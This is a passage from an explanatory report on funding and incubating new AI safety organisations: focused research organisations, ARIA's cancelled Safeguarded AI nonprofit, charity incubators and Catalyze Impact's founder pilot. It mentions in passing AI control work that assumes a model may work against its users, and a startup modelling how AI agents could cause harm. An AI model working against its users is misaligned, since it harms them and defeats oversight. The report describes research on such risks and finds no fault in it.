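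The Lean FRO has a stronger connection to AI safety. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs, and a program then checks every step. The same technique, called formal verification, can show that software meets its specification. The check does not rely on trusting the author, so if an AI agent had to supply a proof with its code, Lean would reject a faulty proof however convincing the agent's explanation was.

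A proof only shows that a program meets its specification, though. Engineers can specify that a program must never read another user's files, but specifying that a chatbot must never manipulate anyone is much harder. Lean can therefore help secure the software around an AI model without guaranteeing how the model itself will behave.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and for several years he and Sebastian Ullrich were the only people adding code to it. In autumn 2021, Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a Lean centre (Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A week later, Convergent Research asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they wanted to turn Lean into a new type of nonprofit. They launched it in July 2023 with a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use and able to handle larger projects (Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*).

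In 2024 Google DeepMind used Lean in AI programs that performed at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company Harmonic reached gold-medal level the following year, also with Lean. Much of the credit belongs to the decade of work on Lean before the FRO existed. Still, the FRO's founders wanted a dedicated engineering organisation even though a university had just received $20 million for Lean. This is some evidence for the gap that Rodriques and Marblestone described.

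Convergent may yet launch an FRO for AI safety. Marblestone and colleagues said in 2025 that they were investigating how FROs could help with controlling AI systems. The donors named in Convergent Research's *About us* include Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures, both of which support AI safety projects.

### Five teams and two launches in Britain

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, hired Convergent Research to find and train founders for at least one British FRO. Founders could propose work on mathematics for safe AI, among other subjects. Convergent's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* suggested a budget of £10 million to £14 million over three to five years, less than its usual range.

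Nearly 100 teams applied, and five took part in a six-month residency in 2025. Participants could receive £20,000 each and keep their existing jobs, but had to commit 20 hours a week to training and planning. They then pitched to a panel of funders. One team worked on hardware-enabled governance for AI, meaning features built into chips or computers that could help enforce rules on how people use them.

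The hardware team was not among those that ARIA and Convergent Research launched in April 2026. Convergent announced £14 million for Meridial, which is building a microscopy system to track connections in living brains, and £7 million for Echo Labs, which will measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. About one in 50 applications led to a launch. The residency gave the unsuccessful teams time to test their plans before anyone left a job.

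### The Safeguarded AI organisation

ARIA also tried to create a new organisation for AI safety itself. The original plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Some teams would write the tools for specifications and proofs, and a new nonprofit would do the machine learning needed for AI systems to use them.

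ARIA's search for founders lasted more than a year, starting in August 2024 with *Request for EOI TA2* (2024). In April 2025, in its *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025), it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to write full proposals. In June it invited anyone, including teams without this funding, to compete for a single £18 million award.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) required the organisation to be a British nonprofit with excellent cybersecurity and a board devoted to the public interest. Universities and companies could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, but they could set up a separate nonprofit. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They had until 1 October 2025 to submit 30 to 50 pages.

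The organisation resembled an FRO in its budget and single purpose, though ARIA did not call it one. The plan was looser than an FRO's, in that ARIA encouraged applicants to list many research directions and expect to drop most of them, and wanted the organisation to find long-term funding so that it could continue after the programme ended in 2027.

The organisation never started. ARIA moved away from the plan late in 2025 and now lists the call as cancelled on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. It explains on the programme's main page that frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. It decided to improve the proof tools for the next generation of AI to use, instead of paying for specialised AI systems to use them. The programme now concentrates on those tools and on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware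 are secure.

Cancelling then was much cheaper for ARIA than discovering the problem halfway through an £18 million award. The applicants had more to lose, since some had spent months designing an organisation and persuading other donors to support it. An announced award, like OpenAI's promise of computing power to Superalignment, may not be delivered, so founders should be slow to resign from their jobs because of one.

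### Three safety proposals

The three proposals below are invented, and the verdicts are an independent analysis based on Convergent Research's published criteria. Convergent has not assessed the proposals. In *About Focused Research Organizations*, Convergent asks for measurable milestones that a team of 10 to 30 can reach in a limited time, and for a product that many other researchers will use. It also asks why a university, company or other existing institution could not do the work.

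**A shared interpretability toolset.** The first team wants to build free software for examining what happens inside AI models. The team could promise to cut the cost of a standard analysis tenfold, or to support every major open-weight model within two weeks of its release. Most of the work is engineering that would not lead to papers, and it needs people who could earn far more in industry. Convergent gives both as good reasons to set up a new organisation. But if AI companies would pay for the software, the team should start a company, because Convergent rejects business ideas whose founders merely want charitable money. The toolset fits the criteria well if the founders can name its users and explain why a commercial version would not serve them.

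The second team has an open-ended theory agenda. It wants to find mathematical reasons to trust advanced AI and to follow its best ideas wherever they lead, so it cannot say what it will have built in five years. The proposal resembles two mistakes Convergent warns against: gathering 20 excellent researchers to work on whatever interests them, and attacking a field's biggest intellectual problem directly. A university centre or a large nonprofit with a standing research programme, such as the one described in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, would suit the team better than a focused research organisation. One piece of the work might still suit a focused research organisation, for example a library of existing results that the team translates into Lean for other researchers to build on.

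**A permanent auditing body.** The third team wants to check AI developers' models and safety controls for as long as developers release models. The project doesn't suit an FRO because it has no end date and fees could fund the service. An FRO could, however, spend three to five years building the test software and datasets, then pass them to a permanent auditor. The founders would need to find that auditor early, since it would know which tests it could use.

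Our three researchers' evaluation method could become part of such a test collection, but developing it is too small a project for an FRO. The $600,000 they hope to raise is 3% of a $20 million FRO budget. They would do better to develop the method under a fiscal sponsor and consider an FRO only if many other groups want to use it.

### Goals in a field that keeps changing

Convergent says that an FRO may change its strategy but not its goals. Keeping goals fixed is difficult in AI safety, because a new model can solve a problem or make it irrelevant within months. ARIA's plan was out of date less than 18 months after the agency began looking for founders.

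Convergent has loosened its approach. Its early FROs copied the detailed milestones of DARPA, the US defence research agency, but even in biology the teams could not predict the right milestones years ahead. Marblestone and colleagues now recommend a fixed long-term aim, with near-term goals that the team revises several times a year. They also set go/no-go points, at which the team tests its premise and may abandon the project. Rodriques told FAS that five years is only a guideline, and that a mission may need three or seven.

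Letting founders rewrite most of their milestones is sensible, but it gives donors less to hold a team to. Someone has to judge whether the founders are adapting to events or excusing poor progress. Convergent does this through its board seats. An FRO that started without Convergent would need a board with enough technical knowledge to do the same.

Lean shows that a fixed aim can remain worthwhile despite rapid progress in AI. In one project on the Lean FRO's fourth-year roadmap, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers assess them. Better AI has made a proof checker more useful, but made ARIA's planned specialised systems look less worthwhile. Founders could ask what would happen to their product if models improved twice as fast as they expect. Demand for an interpretability toolset might then grow, but a new kind of model could make much of the software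 useless.

### Finding an anchor donor

A promising FRO can fail to start because nobody will give the first $10 million. Convergent looks for donor interest before it helps founders write the full proposal. This spares founders wasted effort, but it also lets a few wealthy people decide which ideas go forward. Rodriques calls the process "somewhat ad hoc". The process is a particular problem for AI safety if the most likely donors made their money from AI companies, since an FRO that tests those companies' models should not depend on them.

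Marblestone and colleagues say that raising money midway is even harder, because a fast-moving team cannot easily wait for it. Convergent therefore tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start, preferably from several donors. FRO proponents quoted by the National Academies also want more "seedling" projects, in which a small team tests the riskiest assumptions before anyone pays for the full organisation. This would help safety founders, who could show donors a working prototype, or drop the idea cheaply if the tests failed.

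Governments could replace some of the matchmaking with open competitions. In late 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme of up to $1 billion for independent research organisations. But government funders can change their minds too, as ARIA did.

### Who maintains the product

Researchers may come to depend on an FRO's tool just as the money for its engineers runs out. Rodriques and Marblestone expected this in 2020 and suggested new facilities to host and maintain what FROs produce. Convergent now has founders plan for the handover before launch, and each FRO recruits a committee of experts to help it find users and partners.

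Safeguarded AI also had a plan for maintaining its proof tools. The teams writing them were to hand over the code in 2027 to the new machine learning organisation. ARIA then cancelled that organisation, which left the tools without a future maintainer. ARIA says it will turn them into open infrastructure, but someone will still have to fix bugs after the programme ends.

Lean is in a better position. The financier Alex Gerko has given the FRO $5 million, half of a $10 million gift described in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*. The FRO aims to make Lean self-sustaining, and its five-year mission runs until July 2028. Convergent's donors include Harmonic, whose mathematical AI relies on Lean, and Amazon's cloud computing business, which employs de Moura. These companies have commercial reasons to keep Lean working. A safety toolset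 used mainly by academics and small nonprofits would have far fewer customers like these, so its founders would need to raise money for maintenance while they still had a staff.

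## The first incubators and the models they copied, 2020 to 2023

Fiscal sponsors and Convergent Research mostly work with founders who can already describe their project in detail. An incubator can start earlier, with people who may lack a co-founder, money or even an idea. The first incubator for projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future opened in April 2020, and at least three similar efforts followed by 2023. They drew on the older models of the commercial accelerator and Charity Entrepreneurship, a British charity that launches other charities.

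### What accelerators do for companies

A commercial accelerator takes a cohort of young companies through a programme lasting a few months. It offers advice, introductions and usually some money, often in exchange for shares. At the end, the founders pitch to investors. The best known accelerator is Y Combinator. Most of the companies in a cohort can fail without ruining the accelerator, because its shares in one very successful company can cover the losses on the rest.

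It is hard to tell whether accelerators improve companies or merely pick good ones. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018), in *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, studied this problem using Start-Up Chile, an accelerator sponsored by the Chilean government. It gave companies money and shared workspace but gave only some of them entrepreneurship schooling, so the researchers could study the two kinds of help separately.

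The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a selection cut-off with those just below it. Suppose a programme admits the 100 companies with the highest scores. The companies ranked 100th and 101st are probably about equally promising, so if those just above the cut-off later do much better than those just below it, the programme is the likely reason.

Companies that received schooling together with money and workspace performed significantly better. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that money and workspace alone made a difference. In a 2015 draft, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance*, they speculated that mentors helped by opening their networks to founders and holding them to account as a board would.

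The study does not show that schooling would work without the money, because every company that received the schooling also received the money. The method also provides evidence mainly about companies near the cut-off, with little about those that were clearly the strongest. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee consider their results most relevant to accelerators that attract young companies.

Some of this probably applies to nonprofits too. Researchers who run their own project have no manager to ask why the work is late, and an experienced mentor could do that. But the finding about money may not apply, because a company can sell something while it looks for investors, whereas an AI safety nonprofit usually has no customers and may be unable to start without a grant.

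Introductions are also harder to value when there are few funders. If a programme introduces its graduates to the only three foundations that support their kind of work, the graduates may raise more money while other nonprofits raise less. Comparing graduates with rejected applicants would then make the programme look successful, even if the field as a whole had gained nothing.

### Charity Entrepreneurship's model

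Charity Entrepreneurship, which has also called itself Ambitious Impact since 2024, chooses ideas before it chooses founders. It works mainly on global health and animal welfare. Charity Entrepreneurship (2025), in its annual report for the year to March 2025, and *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*, its page for applicants, describe the process:

1. Researchers compare a long list of ideas. In 2024 they started with about 240 ideas in global health and recommended four. In animal welfare they started with about 130 and recommended three.
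2. Recruiters reduce thousands of applications to the best 10 to 20 people for each programme. Applicants complete two tests of about three hours each and two interviews.
3. The participants train for about two months. They do small projects with one another, which lets them try out possible co-founders before they commit to one.
4. Each team picks an idea and writes a proposal with a budget.
5. Staff comment on the proposal and send it to the Seed Network, a group of about 30 individual donors who decide whether to fund it.
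6. A fiscal sponsor, often Players Philanthropy Fund, holds the grant for a charity that has not yet registered.

Participants in Charity Entrepreneurship's programme have training, a stipend and a group of possible co-founders from the first day. The stipend is normally $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and participants who don't found a charity receive it for two more months. After the launch, the founders run the charity themselves, with some continuing advice. Charity Entrepreneurship can reject an applicant or decline to back a proposal, but once a charity is running, later donors have more power than it does to close the charity.

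The four charities launched in autumn 2024 raised $647,000 in seed funding, an average of about $162,000. The next five averaged about $130,000. Charity Entrepreneurship later announced $696,000 for another four, or $174,000 each. It expects about 95% of projects in its next animal welfare round, which begins in February 2027, to receive between $150,000 and $190,000.

These grants are small by the standards of AI research. Our three researchers, at $200,000 a year each, would spend $190,000 in less than four months. They also already have a team and an idea, so they would gain little from the matching and research that distinguish this model from an accelerator.

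In the 2027 round, participants may develop their own answer to a problem that the researchers have identified, instead of carrying out a finished plan as in the original model. They also get three more months of funding to test their approach before they ask for a seed grant.

### A good record, with few figures on closures

By early 2023 Charity Entrepreneurship had launched 23 charities. It estimated that 40% of them were at least as cost-effective as the strongest in their fields, another 40% were making progress but had less clear results, and the remaining 20% had "already shut down or might in the future" (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2023).

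Some readers doubted this. One pointed out that the charities were young and small, and that even well-run charities often turn out to be ineffective. Another asked whether the measurement was circular, since researchers who pick an idea because they estimate it will do a lot of good cannot use the same estimate to prove that the charity succeeded. Joey Savoie, a co-founder, agreed that this was a valid concern and said the remedy was outside evaluation.

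By March 2025, nine of the charities, almost 20% of all those launched, had received money from GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health charities. This funding is better evidence of success than an internal rating. The figure probably understates the number of successes, because an excellent animal charity would not qualify for GiveWell's money.

In September 2025, Savoie estimated that about a third of the incubator's charities become leaders in their field, compared with perhaps one in ten charities started by other founders in the effective altruism movement. Savoie said part of this advantage came from reputation, because some funders preferred the incubator's charities to identical ones from elsewhere. A new incubator that copied the training would still have to build its own reputation.

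Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) reports that it has launched more than 50 charities since 2018 and that they have raised over $68 million. Its figures for how many people they have reached are less reliable. The same announcement gives both 75 million and 35 million, while the annual report gives 47 million. Reach is also a weak measure, since one commenter in Uganda offered to reach a million people there with any message for $10,000.

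A recent count of closures is hard to find. *Our Track Record*, on the charity's website, lists its charities by launch year without marking any that have closed. The 2023 estimate also combined charities that had closed with those that might close. To find out how many of the 50 are still running, a reader would have to check each one.

### Why it discourages imitators

Charity Entrepreneurship often hears from people who want to start a similar incubator, and *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* advises most of them against it. It argues that later funding is a bigger obstacle for new charities than seed funding. A typical charity needs $150,000 for its first year but about $2 million for the following four. Donors will usually pay for the first year, but far fewer will support a charity that has outgrown a seed grant and is still too small for a major foundation.

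In March 2025 it secured $500,000 a year for three years to help with this problem by funding charities between one and three years old. Its example budgets are $250,000 for a charity's second year and $400,000 for its third, so the full $1.5 million would fund about two charities for both years. It launched nine in that financial year, so most will depend on other donors.

Good founders are scarce too. Charity Entrepreneurship says the best fifth of its founders produce most of the impact, and that its selection process predicts fairly well who they will be. Doubling the number of participants would therefore produce much less than double the benefit.

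Y Combinator can accept weaker startups on average, because a larger cohort may still bring in more money overall. But charities compete for limited donations, and donors do not reliably choose the best, so a mediocre charity can take money from a good one. This risk is smaller in AI safety as long as funders such as Coefficient Giving are short of good applications.

Charity Entrepreneurship has also tried something closer to the commercial model. Its Founding to Give programme helped people start companies if they pledged to give effective charities half of what they earned from selling the companies. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) reports that two cohorts drew more than 3,000 applications and produced 24 companies from 38 founders. The direct cost was about £260,000 per cohort, or roughly £22,000 per company.

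They ended the programme in June 2026 to focus on nonprofits. They now favour incubators that specialise in one industry, because participants are more likely to find a suitable co-founder in them and advisers know the right customers and investors. The organisers of the first longtermist incubator had reached a similar view five years earlier.

### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship project

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a major priority, and reducing risks from AI is one of longtermists' main concerns. The *Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship* ran from April 2020 to May 2021, according to its EA Forum entry. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan wanted to find out how to help people start longtermist charities and companies. Open Philanthropy awarded them $680,000, and the project spent about $300,000.

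The team began with a survey to find out who was interested. More than 250 people answered, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. The team then tried three kinds of help.

The largest was a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2020. Ten people joined and one dropped out. They worked about 16 hours a week, met coaches and looked for ideas. The nine who finished formed seven groups, some with only one member, and could ask a panel of funders for up to $100,000.

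Five groups applied and three were offered funding. One offer was for $53,000 over six months, to study practical ways of protecting life and improving productivity, from cleaner air to preparation for nuclear war. The other two were for $30,000 and $16,000, and the recipients seemed likely to turn them down. One project went ahead. The fellowship had used about $80,000 and 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time.

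The second experiment started with ideas. The team picked 15, found a respected supporter for each, and looked for someone to lead it. People were surprisingly willing to take on somebody else's idea, and about a quarter of the 50 people the team approached applied to be the founder. But only one idea reached the stage where its supporter assessed candidates. Some supporters lost enthusiasm, and several ideas needed months of further research before anyone could sensibly launch them.

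Leung also advised three existing organisations. They liked the sessions, but Leung thought most of the discussions would have happened anyway and stopped.

The project closed mainly because its staff left. One took another job, one went to graduate school, and the third did not want to run it alone. They also had doubts about its value and might have stayed if the results had been better.

Their main conclusion was that experienced founders were scarce and ideas were less developed than they had expected. They advised against a general incubator or a longtermist Y Combinator. An investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a badly run project on AI or biological weapons could do serious harm. They preferred small, specialised programmes led by people who know the subject.

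One reader objected that the team was asking too much of founders. Nick Bostrom had never run an institute before the Future of Humanity Institute, and an incubator exists partly to train people without that experience. Leung largely agreed, and said the team wanted to help less experienced people become ready. This seems right, but it implies a much longer programme than ten weeks of part-time work.

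### Nonlinear

Kat Woods, a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship, and the internet entrepreneur Emerson Spartz started Nonlinear in 2021. They planned to use Charity Entrepreneurship's research methods to find promising ways to make AI safer. They would then fund existing groups, advertise for teams to carry out particular ideas, or start the projects themselves.

One of Nonlinear's early ideas was an agency to find personal assistants for leading AI safety researchers. Commenters asked how it would judge ideas when neither founder had a background in technical safety research. Woods replied that the organisation would begin with non-technical projects, collect ideas from existing safety organisations and recruit expert advisers.

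Nonlinear later adopted a much larger goal: it aimed to launch dozens of charities and increase tenfold the number of talented people working on longtermism. It believed that the movement had plenty of talent but too few organisations to employ it, and that a single founder whose charity hired 100 people could transform the field.

The best-known product of this work is the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that uses text-to-speech software to read out articles. It is useful, but much smaller in scale than a charity with 100 employees. It is hard to find figures for how many founders Nonlinear supported, or a public account of what happened to the plan for dozens of charities. Nonlinear's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether Charity Entrepreneurship's methods work for AI safety.

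### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, called its Refine programme an "incubator", but the programme aimed to produce researchers with new agendas rather than to start organisations. Other training programmes usually placed newcomers under an established researcher, whose approach they learned. People who wanted to try something else got almost no feedback, according to *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Conjecture's explanation of the programme.

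Five people spent about three months in a programme at Conjecture's offices in 2022. The programme paid for their travel and housing and gave them about $3,000 a month. They were to spend the first month studying the alignment problem and existing approaches to it, and the other two developing and testing their own research ideas. They did not have to work on Conjecture's agenda.

The organiser's retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), reports a result of "0/5" against the original aim of radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

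All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Refine would have looked like a clear success if Conjecture had reported only the survey, and the gap between the two results is a reason to treat such surveys with caution.

The organiser blamed recruitment first. Conjecture had advertised in effective altruist and rationalist circles, which was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. It had also admitted people who lacked at least one trait needed for independent research, such as tolerance for its emotional and financial strain. The organiser also thought the programme should have taught more at the start and challenged participants' assumptions sooner.

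The organiser did not run a second cohort. Doing it properly would have taken more effort, the SERI MATS training programme was already expanding alignment research, and the organiser thought direct research at Conjecture was a better use of time. The organiser had also come to doubt the aim of training people to find new approaches, because it leaves the hardest part of the problem to them.

Three months was probably too short for anyone to develop a radically new agenda. Bostrom spent about five years on the project that became *Superintelligence*. A fairer test would have been to fund a few of the participants for another year and then look at what they produced.

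### Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team

The most systematic of the early attempts was at Rethink Priorities, the think tank that also sponsors outside projects. From April to December 2023, its Existential Security Team looked for new projects to reduce existential risk from AI. Ben Snodin, who led the team, describes how it narrowed the field:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Ideas on the first list | About 300 |
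| Ideas the team considered seriously | 19 |
| Ideas for which it looked for founders | 4 |
| Founding teams it expected to support | 1 |

The one team was due to start in January 2024 with about $65,000 from Rethink Priorities. Its project would prepare university students worried about AI for careers in US policy. The staff had also begun an AI advocacy project, which they ran themselves.

All this took about two and a half years of full-time work, spread across several people. Snodin estimated that five full-time staff with similar skills could launch about two projects a year. Assuming each person costs $120,000 a year, each launch would cost $300,000 in salaries, not counting the new organisation's own spending. That might still be good value if the project became as successful as Epoch, but a funder could also give the money directly to an existing team.

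Rethink Priorities moved away from incubation at the end of 2023. Snodin gives three main reasons. Money was harder to raise than the team had expected, even allowing for the changes since mid-2022, which included the collapse of FTX. AI projects needed founders with specialist knowledge and contacts, which ruled out many good entrepreneurs. And there were fewer strong founders than the team had hoped.

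Funders were also sceptical of incubation itself. Some thought the field might need better projects, not more of them. Others suspected that founders do best with their own ideas, or thought the team lacked the right experience. Its members were fairly junior, though some had co-founded organisations before.

Snodin had doubts about the research method too. The team had scored ideas against weighted criteria, but it knew too little about each project for the scores to add much to its first impressions. It might have learned more by talking at length to people at the centre of the field. Several ideas needed an existing organisation, rather than a new one, to take them up, and at least one area that had seemed neglected turned out to be crowded.

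### Ideas, founders or money

The organisers disagreed about what was in short supply:

| Programme | Ideas | Founders | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship | Many, but few worked out | Hundreds interested, few experienced | Available, mostly in small amounts with frequent checks |
| Nonlinear | To come from its own research and existing safety groups | Plenty of talent | Waiting for charities to spend it |
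| Refine | No radically new agendas | Too similar to one another | Not among the reasons for stopping |
| Existential Security Team | About 300, with four good enough to pursue | Fewer than expected | Scarcer than expected |

The disagreement about money arose mostly because longtermist funders were expanding when Nonlinear made its plans but had become much more cautious by 2023. An incubator can do little about funders' caution, and funding cuts hurt new organisations especially badly because they have no reserves.

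The accounts agree more about the shortage of founders. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship project and the Existential Security Team both struggled to find people who knew the subject and could also run an organisation, and Charity Entrepreneurship reports a shortage in its own fields. But founders may have been scarce partly because the offers were poor. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship project's funders offered one pair $30,000 for three months, and the Existential Security Team could not promise much financial security either. Snodin acknowledges that this may have put off the most experienced candidates. Someone with a good job and a mortgage who would turn down three months' salary might well found an organisation if guaranteed two years' pay.

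The programmes also drew most of their recruits from effective altruism and nearby communities, so their reports of a shortage are not fully independent of one another. None made a serious attempt to recruit experienced entrepreneurs from outside those communities, an approach Snodin lists as still worth trying.

The problem with ideas may be harder to fix. In global health, researchers can use trials to estimate what a charity would cost per life saved, then hand the plan to capable founders who are new to the subject. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that a project to improve hospitals' oxygen supplies would cost $2,500 per life saved. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a new AI evaluation, because its value depends heavily on who runs it and whether developers cooperate. The experts Leung's team consulted also said that the best ideas depended on the people available.

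This is a good reason to doubt that Charity Entrepreneurship's model would transfer unchanged, but none of the early programmes tested its combination of a cohort, vetted ideas and a network of donors who regularly fund graduates. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship fellowship had only the cohort, and the Existential Security Team had only the vetted ideas. Catalyze Impact, which modelled itself on Charity Entrepreneurship, later came closer to testing the full model.

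## Founder programmes for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In late 2023, as Rethink Priorities was giving up on incubation, others were arguing that AI safety needed many more new organisations, and some were planning programmes to start them.

Marius Hobbhahn made the best-known version of the argument in September 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research. Hobbhahn had seen strong candidates fail to get jobs at Apollo and at AI companies, or even places on training programmes, and guessed, without a formal method, that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as openings. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the higher one also included those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor.

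Hobbhahn conceded that joining an existing organisation is normally wiser than founding one, but argued that existing ones were growing too slowly and that few people with families would live on short grants for independent research. Hobbhahn also argued that a failed organisation would do the field little harm, since its staff could take what they had learned to another. Some critics said the field lacked good research agendas rather than organisations. Hobbhahn replied that a new group could spend its first year reproducing or extending other people's work and develop its own ideas along the way.

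Ryan Kidd made a related case in *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025. Kidd co-directs MATS, a programme that trains researchers under established mentors. Applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50% a year, but the number of researchers in the field was growing by only 25%. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but at 25% a year it would grow about sixfold.

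Kidd blamed this partly on status. Researchers get more respect than people who build organisations, and often better pay and better access to offices and advisers. Temperament matters too, because the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI often don't enjoy raising money and launching products. Kidd also thought that grantmakers had held back young organisations, sometimes on purpose, and that incubators had arrived late.

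### Judgement before founding

A critic who replied at length under Kidd's post also wants more organisations, but thinks founders must understand the problem first. A company that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, but an AI safety nonprofit has no such test, so its founders have to notice for themselves when they are working on the wrong thing.

The critic predicted that if the field simply encouraged young people to start something, they would build reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks that developers use to train models by rewarding success) and sell them to the largest AI companies. In the critic's view, this work would look like safety research but would probably make matters worse. The critic would rather back people who have published their own strategic thinking or spent a long time working under someone who has.

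Kidd knew of only two startups from the AI safety community that fitted this description, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. Kidd's count also depends on a judgement about which of the 150 organisations really promote safety, which is the question in dispute.

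Kidd and the critic also disagreed about selection. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd said participants' technical ability had risen throughout. The critic thought a falling acceptance rate was what one would expect if more people were applying for the pay and prestige, and believed that recent participants understood less about why AI might be dangerous. Kidd rejected this, but agreed that recent participants spent more time on experiments and less on strategy than those of three years earlier.

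The critic's argument is most convincing for companies that sell to AI developers, because a sale shows only that the developer found the product useful. It is less convincing for our three researchers, because others can inspect their evaluation method before anyone funds it. A programme can also test a founder's plan before helping to build an organisation around it, though programming ability is much easier to test than judgement.

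### Catalyze raises a fifth of its budget

Catalyze Impact began work shortly before Hobbhahn's essay appeared. Its founder, Alexandra Bos, had been among roughly the top 3% of applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship. In its 2023 funding proposal, Catalyze Impact planned a three-month programme for up to 20 people, with one month online and two in London. Researchers with promising proposals would meet experienced organisers who might become their co-founders. At the end, participants would present their plans to donors.

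The budget was $635,000, or about $32,000 per participant. It included $295,000 for stipends and accommodation and $139,000 for four staff over eight months. Most of the rest was for offices, travel and a 15% reserve. Participants would receive roughly $2,400 a month, which Catalyze considered low.

Kidd gave Catalyze $15,000, enough to keep it running for three months, and published some reservations with the donation. Two of the three team members, including Bos, had little experience of founding or expanding organisations, and none of the three had much experience of choosing AI safety projects to fund. Kidd also thought the field might have too few senior researchers to lead many new groups, and recommended a small trial before a large programme. Kidd disclosed being an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and a co-founder of the London office it hoped to use.

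Catalyze had to follow this advice because it lacked money. It had said even a reduced programme would need at least $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and decided to go ahead with an adjusted version.

Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* set out how the pilot would work:

1. In November and December 2024, participants would work together online on short projects, to find out whether they would make good co-founders.
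2. They would then decide whether to commit to each other, and Catalyze would decide which teams should continue.
3. In January the remaining teams would work in London on their plans and fundraising, with help from mentors and a stipend for those who asked for one.
4. In early February they could pitch to Catalyze's networks of donors and investors.

The pilot therefore had one month in person instead of two. Catalyze had warned in its original proposal that moving more of the programme online would make it harder to judge whether co-founders suited each other.

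The donor network was open to anyone able to give $15,000 a year, and the investor network to anyone able to invest $20,000. Catalyze Impact expected donors to consider three to six proposals in each round and to provide about $50,000 to $300,000 in early funding. That would pay for our three researchers, whose combined cost is $600,000 a year, for one to six months.

### Eleven organisations

More than 200 people applied to the pilot, and Catalyze Impact introduced eleven organisations at the end. They were more varied than the technical research groups it had planned to support. TamperSec was designing a secure box that detects tampering with AI chips. More Light wanted to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Netholabs was recording the brain activity of mice as a step towards emulating whole brains in software. Luthien was turning research on AI control, which assumes that a model may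 be working against its users, into software that companies could deploy.

Catalyze published how much its donor network gave to three of the organisations. Luthien received nearly $190,000 within two months of its founding. Wiser Human, which models how AI agents could cause harm and tests safeguards against them, received $15,000. Coordinal Research, which closed in 2026, received $110,000.

Luthien sought $500,000 and got more than a third of it, while Wiser Human sought $400,000 and got less than 4%. Even so, Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, had more than a year's runway within three months of the programme. Francesca Gomez, a co-founder of Wiser Human, said the pilot had produced materials the team later used in larger grant applications.

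At the end of the online phase, 66% of participants said the programme had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The figure was 85% at the end of the London phase, but part of the rise may be due to who remained, since teams whose members did not suit each other were supposed to drop out between the two phases.

In a September 2025 job advertisement, Catalyze Impact wrote that its programme had either made participants' organisations possible or sped them up by an average of 11 months. This average, which reflects how much time participants thought they had saved, is hard to interpret because it may or may not include people who would never have founded anything without the programme. If it leaves them out, it understates what participants believed they had gained. If it includes them, somebody had to choose a number of months to represent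 "never".

### Six targets

Catalyze deserves credit for publishing its targets before the pilot, which few founder programmes do. It set them for the full $635,000 version, so a programme on a much smaller budget could miss some without having gone badly.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 8 suitable researchers and 8 suitable entrepreneurs take part | No count published |
| At least 30% of the organisations each raise over $1 million within a year | No full result published; the three published sums are all below $200,000 |
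| Good research within two years, for example four papers at leading machine-learning conferences | Not due until early 2027 |
| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | Not published; Catalyze reported how valuable participants found their time instead |
| At least three in five participants find a co-founder and still work with them four months later | Not published |
| Participants meet an average of 20 people they could ask for a favour | Not published |

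To meet its target with eleven organisations, Catalyze needed four of them to raise more than $1 million each. By March 2026 it had incubated about 15, and most of them had raised six- or seven-figure sums, according to a copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. At least eight had therefore raised $100,000 or more, which is a good result for such a cheap pilot. But the website doesn't separate six-figure sums from seven-figure ones, so it doesn't show whether Catalyze met its target.

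Most of the founders sought less than $1 million. Eight asked for between $50,000 and $700,000, while TamperSec could use up to $2 million. Perhaps Catalyze set its target according to what it thought a serious research organisation would need, while the founders asked for what they thought they could get.

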